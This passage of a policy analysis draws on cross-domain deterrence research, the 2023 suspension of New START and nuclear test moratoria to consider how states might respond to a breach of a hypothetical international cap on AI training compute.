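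### How the United States has crossed domains

In *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, Nacht, Schuster and Uribe present case studies of the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They found that the United States generally stayed in the domain where a crisis began and moved into others only later. When it did move, it was usually cautious and tried to avoid provoking retaliation.

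Speakers at a 2014 seminar at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a similar account of past US crises. But in *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes*, Vince (2015) also reports some historical evidence that cross-domain acts may look escalatory to some adversaries. Vince doesn't name the speakers or claim that they agreed with one another.

Whether the United States responded in kind during the Cuban Missile Crisis depends on how one describes the crisis. After the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States imposed a naval blockade, threatened an air campaign and changed its nuclear posture. Only the change in nuclear posture was in kind, unless one counts the whole confrontation as a single military domain. A government that thinks it is staying in one domain may therefore seem to its rival to be using three.

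Stuxnet is the closest of the three cases to an AI breach, because its target was a technical programme that had not yet produced a weapon. Vince records the view that it was meant to delay Iran's nuclear programme, not to deter Iran, and that the delay gave economic sanctions more time to work. The attack didn't start a war, but it led Iran to step up its own cyberattacks. If A sabotaged B's data centre by cyberattack, it would have to expect B to respond in the same way.

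Three prominent cases can't show how often caution works. All three also involve a country that was usually stronger than its opponent and could risk starting with limited measures.

Other governments have avoided using force by retaliating in a less violent domain than the one in which they were hurt. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) mentions two disputes over lost aircraft. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and cyberattacks that blocked access to websites. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States carried out a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike.

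### What the public would support

In historical cases, the kind of attack and the damage it does vary together, so it is hard to tell which a government is reacting to. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe a survey experiment that separated the two. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about an attack on American infrastructure. Slides by Schneider (2018) list nine versions of an attack on a power plant, which combine three means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three results (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

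When the attack killed thousands, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. The death toll was the same in principle, so the means of attack mattered by itself. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people find cyberattacks less frightening because there are no bombs to see and the deaths might come days later. Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, since none had happened.

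The results fit better with people wanting to respond more forcefully to a more frightening attack, whatever field it comes from, than with a preference for answering in kind. Such a preference could explain the lower figure for cyberattacks, but air strikes had the most support after a nuclear attack, which they don't match either.

The individual percentages aren't very precise. If the researchers divided their respondents evenly among nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, and chance could easily produce a 12-point difference between two groups. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is barely larger than that, and the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks is smaller. Kreps and Schneider do report that the lower support for retaliation after cyberattacks was statistically significant. The sample came from Amazon's online labour market, whose workers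 differ from the general public and from the officials who would decide whether to retaliate.

Another survey asked 800 people to choose a response to a crisis involving cyber operations. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). About five in eight of those who chose to escalate therefore preferred diplomatic or economic pressure. But because those options were minor, the survey can't show whether people wanted to avoid cyber operations or just wanted a mild response. A would face the same ambiguity if its public preferred a small tariff to an all-out race.

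Jensen and Valeriano came closer to testing what happens when people can respond in another domain. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute and a recent history of crises. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that even people with more aggressive attitudes tended not to choose military force when they could harm the rival through cyberspace.

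This supports giving A an option between racing and doing nothing. It's weaker evidence that the dispute would then end, because the respondents proposed a strategy for one side and no opponent replied to it. The survey by Kreps and Schneider has the same limitation. Both measure the wish to retaliate, but the danger for A depends on how B would react.

### What officials did in war games

War games have a live opponent, and some involve officials with experience of real decisions. Schneider analysed games held between 2011 and 2016 and found that government officials were reluctant to escalate. According to the Atlantic Council paper's summary of her results, players used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional military strikes and worried that such weapons would increase the risk of nuclear war. A 2016 study from the University of California, Berkeley, also found players reluctant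 to use the most powerful cyber weapons, even in military disputes. In the game The Monkey Cage described, players acting for Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

These results match the surveys in showing that most people hold back, but differ on how escalatory cyber operations are. The survey respondents saw a cyberattack as a way to avoid military force, while the officials in Schneider's games saw it as a step beyond military force. So it may be misleading to tell A that a cyber response is generally calming.

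Part of the explanation may be that the two groups had different operations in mind. Taking down a website for a day is very different from attacking the networks that control nuclear weapons, and officials know more about the second kind of operation. The intensity of the crisis may matter too. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that whether cyber capabilities are stabilising depends on the situation. In the relatively peaceful decades since the Cold War, they have relieved pressure by giving leaders a non-lethal option, but in a more dangerous period the effect could change quickly. If that is right, A can't infer much from calm cyber exchanges before a breach about how B would react after one, when both governments might fear for their security.

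An answer may also cause no escalation because it achieves little. In a policy analysis for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen find that cyber operations so far have been neither escalatory nor particularly effective at achieving decisive results. They also warn that a more aggressive American policy could make escalation more likely without making the operations more effective. If A's answer barely hurts B, B has no reason to retaliate or to go back under the cap. Such an answer would look like a success in a study that measures only escalation.

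Researchers could study AI breaches in the same way. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a game with 580 players to test hypotheses about how emerging technologies affect nuclear stability, so war games can have hundreds of players. An organiser could tell every team that B had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, allow half of the A teams to respond only by racing and the other half only through trade, and then compare how the B teams reacted. If each game needed ten players, 580 people would make 58 games, or 29 for each kind of response. That would still reveal only large effects, because if half the games escalated after one response, chance alone could make the rate after the other differ by about 25 percentage points.

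### More options and more ways to misunderstand them

Most of the evidence so far suggests that being able to respond in more than one domain helps. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, explain why it can also make matters worse. A state with more kinds of response can avoid the most violent ones, but its rival has more possible moves to interpret and less experience of what each means. They describe a working group on cross-domain deterrence that the Pentagon convened in 2010. One of its main worries was that, without a history of use or common norms about new capabilities, a state's attempt to calm a crisis could provoke its adversary to strike first.

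Lindsay and Gartzke expect disputes to be more frequent but less intense when states have more options. When a state can't safely challenge its rival in one field, it looks for another in which the rival hasn't made a credible threat. Germany couldn't get an invasion force past the Royal Navy in 1940, so it tried to win control of the air, and later turned to submarines. Similarly, B might respond to a firm AI limit by hacking A's laboratories or recruiting its researchers, if A had made no threat about either.

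Disputes that are more frequent but less intense could be safer or more dangerous overall. Suppose that states with few options have one serious dispute every ten years, with a 3% chance of war. If more options cut the chance of war to 1% per dispute but lead to four disputes in that decade, the total risk rises to about 4%. Neither Gannon nor Douglass and colleagues can settle this, because they study only crises that occurred. If easy-to-use cross-domain measures make crises more common, comparing one crisis with another will not show that effect.

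Lindsay and Gartzke also distinguish between "winning" and "warning". A capability helps with winning if it improves a state's chances in a fight, and with warning if it shows the other side what the state is willing to do. Aircraft are very useful for attacking an army, but a government can withdraw them quickly, so their presence proves less about its intentions. Ground troops are harder to move out of danger, which makes them a better warning. The American troops in South Korea show that the United States would be involved in a war there from the start.

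Cyber operations can help a state win a conflict but make poor warnings, because an attacker who reveals a way into a network allows the defender to close it. This weakens the case for covert sabotage as a first warning, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because B may mistake a secret intrusion for a hardware fault. If B does detect the intrusion, it may not know whether A was spying or preparing an attack, since the methods are often the same. A tariff is useful mainly as a warning, because it does not affect the military balance or B's chips. A chip embargo can serve as a warning or help A win, so B has to guess which A intends.

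Even if B understands A's purpose, it may think the response is out of proportion. Manzo (2011), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, is concerned that rivals may not agree on how attacks in space and cyberspace compare with attacks elsewhere, partly because they may not agree on what a cross-domain attack is. Manzo points out that if the definition depends on the platforms involved, destroying a satellite with a missile from the ground crosses domains, but destroying it with another satellite doesn't. The owner loses the same thing either way. If the definition depends on effects, what the satellite was doing for forces on land or at sea matters much more.

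For an AI breach, the two ways of counting give very different results. If B's $3.5 billion worth of chips last three years, its run used up roughly $0.9 billion of their value. B could say that it spent its own money, damaged nothing and was hit with a tariff costing $20 billion. A could say that the cost of the run is irrelevant and that the model might give B an advantage worth far more than $20 billion. Each side could sincerely believe that it had been moderate. If A instead responds with an announced run of 10^27 FLOP, it avoids this argument because the response and the breach are measured in the same unit.

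The same disagreement arises in war. At the Livermore seminar, someone cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States attacked Iraq's electricity grid to weaken its forces. Critics considered the attack disproportionate because of its effects on civilians. The seminar notes also describe the danger when adversaries have very different ideas about escalation and don't realise it. If A sees sanctions as a substitute for force and B sees them as preparation for it, A may feel safest when B is most alarmed.

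### A breach that destroys nothing

Almost all of these studies begin with an attack or a military crisis, while B has only trained a model. Douglass and colleagues' dataset does include treaty breaches, which it groups with other unarmed, uncooperative acts such as ending economic cooperation and withdrawing diplomats. By that classification, a trade embargo by A would fall in the same broad group as the breach, but a missile strike would fall in a more dangerous one. Unarmed hostile acts tend to come early in a crisis, which could mean that they lead to armed ones or that governments try them first.

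The dataset can't show how often a treaty breach leads to a crisis. It includes only disputes in which the chance of military hostilities had already risen, so it leaves out breaches that ended in a complaint or a quiet settlement. If most breaches end that way, the recorded cases make breaches look more dangerous than they are.

Whether a state moves to a more or less violent domain seems to matter more than whether it changes domains at all. After losing a jet, Russia could step down from armed force to economic threats. A training run by B involves no violence, so A would be escalating if it responded with sabotage, or with a tariff that put people in B out of work. The finding that cross-domain contests were less violent therefore gives A no reason to expect the same of sabotage. In-kind responses can also escalate out of control, as matching tariffs did in early 2025. But those increases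 came within days of one another, while a matching training run would take A most of a year, leaving far more time for talks.

Public opinion would probably restrain A more after a breach than after an attack. In the survey by Kreps and Schneider, support for air strikes fell to 42% when thousands had died by an unfamiliar means. Support would presumably be lower still if nobody had died and the offence was exceeding a limit on computation. This makes a threat to bomb data centres less credible, but A can't infer from the survey whether its voters would prefer racing or sanctions, because Kreps and Schneider asked about neither. A frightened public might well favour racing, which people can see as catching up rather than retaliation.

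By the time a government decides how to respond to an attack, the attack is also over and much of the damage is known. The harm from B's model lies in the future and depends on what B does with it. A might therefore have several weeks to confirm the breach and consult its allies without losing much. But its estimate of the harm could rise during those weeks if its own researchers found that models of that size were more capable than they had thought. A response that seemed proportionate on the day of the discovery might then seem far too weak, and A would be tempted to increase it. The increase would look like aggression to B, which had done nothing new since the run.

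## Russia's 2023 suspension of New START

The crises in those studies rarely involved an agreed ceiling, but New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, did set one. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, mainly because of the conflict over Ukraine, which the treaty didn't cover. The United States responded by withholding information it owed Russia under the treaty. Both governments promised to respect the numerical ceilings, and as far as anyone can tell they stayed at or near them until the treaty expired in February 2026.

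### What the treaty limited and how each side checked

New START came into force in February 2011 and covered strategic weapons, broadly those that can reach the other country's homeland. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried, so a country could lawfully have somewhat more than 1,550 warheads ready for use.

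Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty relied on inspectors to check. They could make up to 18 visits a year, some at as little as 32 hours' notice. The two governments also exchanged a full database every six months, notified each other when missiles moved, and shared some telemetry (measurements from test flights). A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, dealt with disputes. By February 2023, the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law.

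In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The United States declared 1,419 in March 2023, but it was using its full allowance of 800 launchers and bombers. Both figures became important in the dispute.

### From a travel problem to a suspension

Inspections had stopped by agreement in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and in August it gave notice of an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the American notice had "worked as the trigger", as quoted in JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

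Russia's official explanation for keeping American inspectors out was mostly about travel. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that sanctions had ended normal flights to the United States, that American allies had closed their airspace to Russian inspectors' aircraft, and that transit visas had become harder to get. It also cited the pandemic, and promised to readmit inspectors once the two sides had solved these problems. The ministry didn't mention Western weapons for Ukraine or attacks on Russian bases.

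The treaty let a state temporarily exempt sites from inspection in exceptional cases. Washington replied that this clause was for specific problems at specific sites, and Russia had named none. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission four days before it was due to start, blaming poor relations. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to convene the commission.

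President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February. According to the Kremlin's transcript (2023), he accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russia's strategic bomber bases and then asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites. He ridiculed the idea that strategic weapons had no connection with the fighting in Ukraine. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing from the treaty, but said that before discussing it again, Russia wanted to know how the British and French arsenals would be counted.

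The Russian Foreign Ministry gave a fuller list of reasons the same day. It accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", expanding its missile defences, and removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count by renaming them or declaring them converted to other uses. It promised that Russia would respect the numerical limits for the life of the treaty and would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It added that Russia might reverse the suspension if Washington showed political will and worked towards "general de-escalation". A week later Ryabkov said the United States would have to end its "hostile policy", above all over Ukraine, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

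In little more than six months, Russia's conditions for readmitting inspectors had grown from flights and visas to a change in overall American policy towards Russia. Officials can arrange a visa, but it would have been hard to show that general de-escalation had happened.

### Whose violation came first

The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid." Lawfare quotes two of the treaty's American negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who pointed out that the treaty contained no provision for suspension. Russia relied instead on general treaty law, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia also claimed that the United States had committed a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

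The complaint about converted weapons would be serious if true, because the United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, and another 100 would have put it at least an eighth over the limit. Washington replied that the converted launchers and B-52H bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, that it had shown them to Russia, and that Russian inspectors were welcome to check. It added that the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers. Even if those measures left doubts, more inspections would have been the obvious way to settle them.

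The two governments also contradicted each other about whether Russia had tried to inspect. Putin claimed that the United States had ignored or rejected repeated Russian applications. The State Department said that Russia hadn't given notice of an inspection since 25 February 2020, and that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes. If Putin meant formal notices under the treaty, one of these accounts must be false. The commission was the natural place to compare records, but Russia refused to meet there.

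Russia's worry about its bomber bases is easier to understand. A country whose bases are under attack has reason to keep out officials from a government that is arming the attacker. Washington answered that inspections posed no threat and that the treaty had ways to protect the sites. But the ministry had not raised the worry about the bases when it stopped inspections in August, and by its own account the violations over converted weapons had gone on for a long time, so neither complaint explains the timing very well. Together with Ryabkov's condition for returning, this suggests that the wider conflict over Ukraine was the main cause and that the complaints about the treaty mostly served as legal justification.

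In Moscow's view, however, the treaty had never been separate from the rest of the relationship. The ministry read the treaty's preamble as committing both countries to "indivisible security" and mutual trust, and recalled a Russian statement that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. On this reading, Washington had accepted a link between the treaty and wider relations, then ignored it. But almost any unfriendly act might count as a breach of mutual trust. Both governments know in advance what a ceiling of 1,550 warheads forbids, but with a principle this broad, either can decide afterwards that the other has broken it.

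### The American reply

The United States withheld the database due on 30 March 2023 only after Russia confirmed that it wouldn't send its own. In mid-May the United States still published its overall totals, a small part of the withheld data. On 1 June it stopped sending routine notifications, cancelled Russian inspectors' visas and the clearances for their aircraft, and announced that it wouldn't provide telemetry. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists these steps.

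The department called them countermeasures because, in its view, the treaty was still in force. International law allows a wronged state to withhold some of what it owes to make the other state comply again. Such measures have to be proportionate and reversible.

| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ceilings | Promised to keep them | Kept them, by its own account |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Offered to host them until June 2023 |
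| Six-monthly database | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023, but published totals in May |
| Routine notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused the meetings needed to agree an exchange | Withheld from June 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

The U.S. response was in kind, limited to transparency, and unusually easy to interpret. Each measure matched something Russia had already stopped doing. The United States gave advance notice and said which steps by Russia would end the measures, and Russia had taken all of those steps for years. Russia still refused to change course. American officials had raised the matter with Moscow the week before without success, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

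Russia probably lost too little to care. By the American account, it hadn't asked to inspect for more than three years, so the cancelled visas took away a right it wasn't using. It also still had its own satellites and the totals Washington published in May. Copying the other side's breach, though it looks fair, puts pressure on a government only if that government values what it is about to lose.

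The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, criticises Washington's whole record on arms control violations. It argues that the United States would be better off without arms control agreements until it became more serious about punishing violations. The United States could have retaliated more harshly in kind by loading more warheads onto its missiles. But that would have breached a limit Russia was still promising to respect, and Russia would probably have withdrawn its promise. Economic punishment was hardly more promising, because the United States and its allies had already imposed heavy sanctions over the invasion. Russia would have had no reason to expect them to end in return for a few inspections.

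### The limit as hostage

In the hypothetical case of A and B, A may respond to a breach of the AI cap in another field. Russia instead withdrew cooperation on nuclear arms in response to Western conduct in Ukraine, so a dispute about something else disrupted the treaty. The theory of linkage treats cooperation in a second field as extra security for the limit, but the same link lets a dispute in that field endanger the limit.

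*Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, interprets the suspension as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race. It adds that Russia couldn't have gained much from such a race and would have suffered more than the United States, because its economy was much weaker. Russian officials said they suspended the treaty because they refused to carry on normally with a hostile power. The two explanations are compatible, since Russia could have acted out of anger and also hoped to gain concessions.

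PISM's point about costs helps explain why Russia kept to the ceilings. If it had gone above 1,550 warheads, the United States could have done so too, and Russia would have lost a limit on its richer rival. Stopping inspections did Russia much less harm. It worried Washington, Russia could undo it quickly, and the ceilings still restrained both countries. The Arms Control Association reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called Russia's respect for the ceilings "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill". Ryabkov sounded more self-interested in TASS's *Russia to remain compliant with New START to maintain strategic stability*, judging that the ceilings and the launch notices were enough to keep the strategic balance stable for the time being.

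If Russia wanted concessions, the suspension failed to win them. The State Department declared that it wouldn't stop American support for Ukraine, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss strategic arms whatever else was happening between the two countries. Washington refused to link the two issues and so avoided making concessions to restore the treaty. But it couldn't stop Russia from keeping the treaty suspended over Ukraine, because either party can link two issues without the other's consent.

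### How much each side still knew

The State Department found no significant Russian activity above the limits in 2022. For 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads all year, because Russia had been so close to the limit in its last declaration and had since stopped providing data and access. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2025) quotes the department's "high confidence" in the same report that there had been no large-scale excess. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says the department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. A year later, the department still estimated that Russia hadn't significantly exceeded the caps, according to CBS News.

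So the United States could still rule out a large breach but not a small one. If Russia had last declared 1,400 warheads, the same loss of information would have caused much less doubt. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia had about 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025 (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2026), but that doesn't prove a violation, because the treaty's counting rule for bombers could account for the difference.

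Russia's view of American compliance is harder to judge. Russia never withdrew its complaint about the 100 converted weapons, and without inspections it had no better way to check whether the complaint was valid.

A small excess would also have mattered little. Fifty extra warheads would have been about 3% of the limit, and the Pentagon had concluded years earlier that even a large Russian breakout would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate. Both countries could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about each other's forces for a few years, although each year without inspections made their estimates less reliable.

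### Expiry and after

The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in full in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He thought this required only a statement from Washington, not negotiations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) calls the offer a serious departure from 2023, when Russia had insisted that it couldn't separate arms control from Ukraine. A government that links two issues can evidently separate them again when the link no longer suits it.

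According to the Russian ministry, Washington never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, TASS reported, the ministry declared both countries free to choose their next steps but promised to act responsibly. Russian officials then said they would stay within the old ceilings for as long as the United States did. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed the end of the treaty amid reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have run out in August.

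The treaty had fixed its expiry date in advance, so the suspension didn't cause the expiry. The suspension did make a replacement harder to negotiate, but so did the war, which had already ended the two countries' dialogue on strategic stability in 2022. American aims had also changed. RFE/RL quoted an American official named Yeaw complaining that New START covered "only two blocks out of six". The six blocks were the long-range and shorter-range nuclear forces of the United States, Russia and China. President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China.

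China has little interest in joining a wider arms control agreement because its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. It has 620 usable warheads, compared with 4,400 for Russia and 3,700 for the United States, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Kommersant's *Три в уме* (2026). Russia wants any wider agreement to include France and Britain, which decline because their arsenals are also much smaller.

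In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret in November that nobody had put Putin's offer into effect (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Sputnik also reported that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). The Slovak blogger Nanias notes that they announced no limits, inspections or timetable (*Šen-čen*).

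Any remaining restraint depends on conditional promises that neither country can check through inspections. Just before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began to expand first, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Some domestic safeguards also ended with the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that, while the treaty was in force, the American government had to tell the Senate about any sign that Russia planned to break out of its ceilings.

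### An AI limit in the same position

Suppose B has kept to the cap of 10^26 FLOP, but A imposes new tariffs on B or arms one of its neighbours. B could copy Russia by expelling A's inspectors while promising to stay under the cap. This would put pressure on A without giving A clear proof of a forbidden training run. If the two governments had tied trade to the cap, B could also claim that A broke the bargain first.

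The danger grows with the number of disputes that can affect the limit. If serious trouble has a 10% chance of breaking out each year in one field linked to the limit, the chance of five years without such trouble is 59%. With three linked fields and independent risks, it falls to 21%. These numbers are invented, and a dispute needn't destroy a limit, but the United States and China could have disputes in more than three fields.

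Losing inspections would also harm an AI limit more than it harmed New START. Almost three and a half years passed between Russia's closure of its sites and the treaty's expiry, enough time for B to complete four runs of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips. American satellites could still count Russian silos, but B's forbidden run might look from outside like ten lawful ones. A therefore couldn't be sure of reaching even the State Department's limited conclusion that no large breach had occurred.

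This makes it risky for A to reply as the United States did. If A expelled B's inspectors, B might start a forbidden run out of fear. A could instead keep its own data centres open and answer with something B actually wanted, such as access to chips. Openness would remove one of B's reasons to race, but it probably wouldn't bring B back by itself. The United States offered to receive Russian inspectors for about a year without success.

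A and B could also make inspections harder to interrupt. Russia's first complaints were about flights, airspace and visas. Such problems would matter less if inspectors lived near the data centres or if monitoring devices worked without visitors. B could still expel the inspectors or disconnect the devices, but it would have to do so openly instead of blaming travel problems.

The launch notices continued through the suspension and the American countermeasures, partly because they were made under the 1988 agreement rather than New START. Both governments also had a strong interest in keeping them, since an unannounced missile test might look like an attack. As a similar precaution, A and B could put the reporting of AI accidents in a separate agreement, so that a government that suspended the cap's inspections wouldn't automatically stop warning its rival about a dangerous system.

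## What became of earlier limits after a breach: nuclear testing, Open Skies and Iran

The American strategist Fred Charles Iklé published *After Detection – What?* in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Much of that negotiation concerned whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. The paper's title points to a problem that detection doesn't solve, which is how a state should respond once it has proof of a breach. Eight months later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, so the United States had to decide how to respond without having to detect a test first.

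Governments have had to decide how to respond to breaches of the nuclear test moratorium, the Open Skies Treaty (which opened countries to surveillance flights) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. None of these limits survived in its original form between the states in dispute. A lasting treaty later replaced the test moratorium, but the Iran deal broke down and war followed.

### What the Soviet Union had promised

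The nuclear testing moratorium rested on separate national pledges, not a treaty. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October. Time reported that they promised not to test for one year if, among other conditions, their monitoring system detected no Soviet explosions. In August 1959 they extended the halt to the end of the year, and Moscow said it wouldn't test again until another country did, according to Time.

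President Eisenhower then let the American promise lapse. In December 1959, his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it first. *Time* reported that his administration had planned to move quietly towards new tests in 1960 unless Moscow made concessions, partly because the halt was delaying new warheads. The administration didn't carry out that plan, but France, an American ally that hadn't promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

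It is hard to say which promise the Soviet Union broke when it resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Since the start of 1960, the United States had promised only to give warning before it tested. The Soviet pledge had no end date, but if it applied only until another country tested, it had already lapsed, because France had tested. But neither of the Soviet Union's negotiating partners had tested for almost three years, and both had relied on it to refrain too. It is probably fairest to say that the Soviet Union betrayed an understanding without violating an agreement. A and B could avoid most of this argument by writing down the cap, the parties and the expiry date.

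### Matching the Soviet tests

The White House (1961) condemned the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing for increasing radioactive fallout and the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy, who had already been considering new American tests, appealed personally to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When that failed, he ordered underground tests on 5 September. The first took place two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

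Kennedy responded in kind but more mildly, with underground tests, which release little fallout, while the Soviet Union was testing mostly in the open air. This didn't stop the Soviet series, whose two largest explosions, estimated at 30 and 50 megatons, came in late October, after the American tests had begun. Time reported that by early 1962 the United States had counted some 50 Soviet tests, and a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many respects. That April the United States resumed atmospheric testing as well.

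Washington went from a limited response to a full one in less than eight months, mainly because of what the Soviet Union had learned from its tests. Likewise, A could be tempted to strengthen its response once it learned how capable B's model was.

Negotiations resumed despite the matching tests. In November 1961, with both countries testing, Moscow accepted an American proposal to resume the test-ban conference in Geneva, as the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. According to Atomic Archive, public fear of fallout forced the negotiations. The Cuban missile crisis probably also made both governments more eager to reach an agreement.

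The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to police. American scientists had found by 1959 that seismographs couldn't reliably detect underground explosions below about 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries therefore restored only the part of the old limit that each could check from a distance, and kept testing underground for almost three decades.

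An AI limit might not recover in the same way. Fallout was a visible harm that reached voters in the countries that caused it. If A and B each trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and nothing went wrong for two years, the public might see no reason to demand that they stop.

### Staying ready to test again

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the government adopted four safeguards: continued underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, better detection of foreign tests, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly. To stay ready, the United States maintained facilities at Johnston Island in the Pacific. In early 1962 Kennedy had wanted any new agreement to include inspections against secret preparations for tests, but after 1963 the United States made such preparations openly.

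The programme addressed a weakness that the Soviet resumption of testing had exposed. The United States had needed nearly eight months to respond with atmospheric tests of its own, and in a repeated game a slower response deters less. Neither country tested in the atmosphere again, as one would expect if the threat of quick in-kind retaliation works. But both could lawfully develop weapons through underground tests, so they had much less to gain from a breach than B would have from exceeding a cap on all large training runs.

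Readiness to test still causes suspicion. Rusten (2026) points out in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes that would let them resume nuclear explosions. In 2023, satellite images showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at all three countries' test sites, which could be precautions or preparations to resume testing.

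### The return of the argument in 2025 and 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground tests too, but it hasn't come into force because nine states whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each observe their own moratorium on testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified. It promised not to test unless the United States did.

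In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", just after President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. Those tests were of delivery systems, not nuclear explosions, so it wasn't clear what Trump wanted to match. His energy secretary soon said the order didn't cover explosive tests. Putin still told his military to prepare options, and his spokesman said Russia would match any American test. TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures* noted in November 2026 that Washington still hadn't specified whether it would carry out explosive tests.

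The United States has since accused China and Russia of testing first. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He argued that Chinese and Russian tests justified "parallel steps", according to Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that he didn't elaborate on the charge against Russia. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

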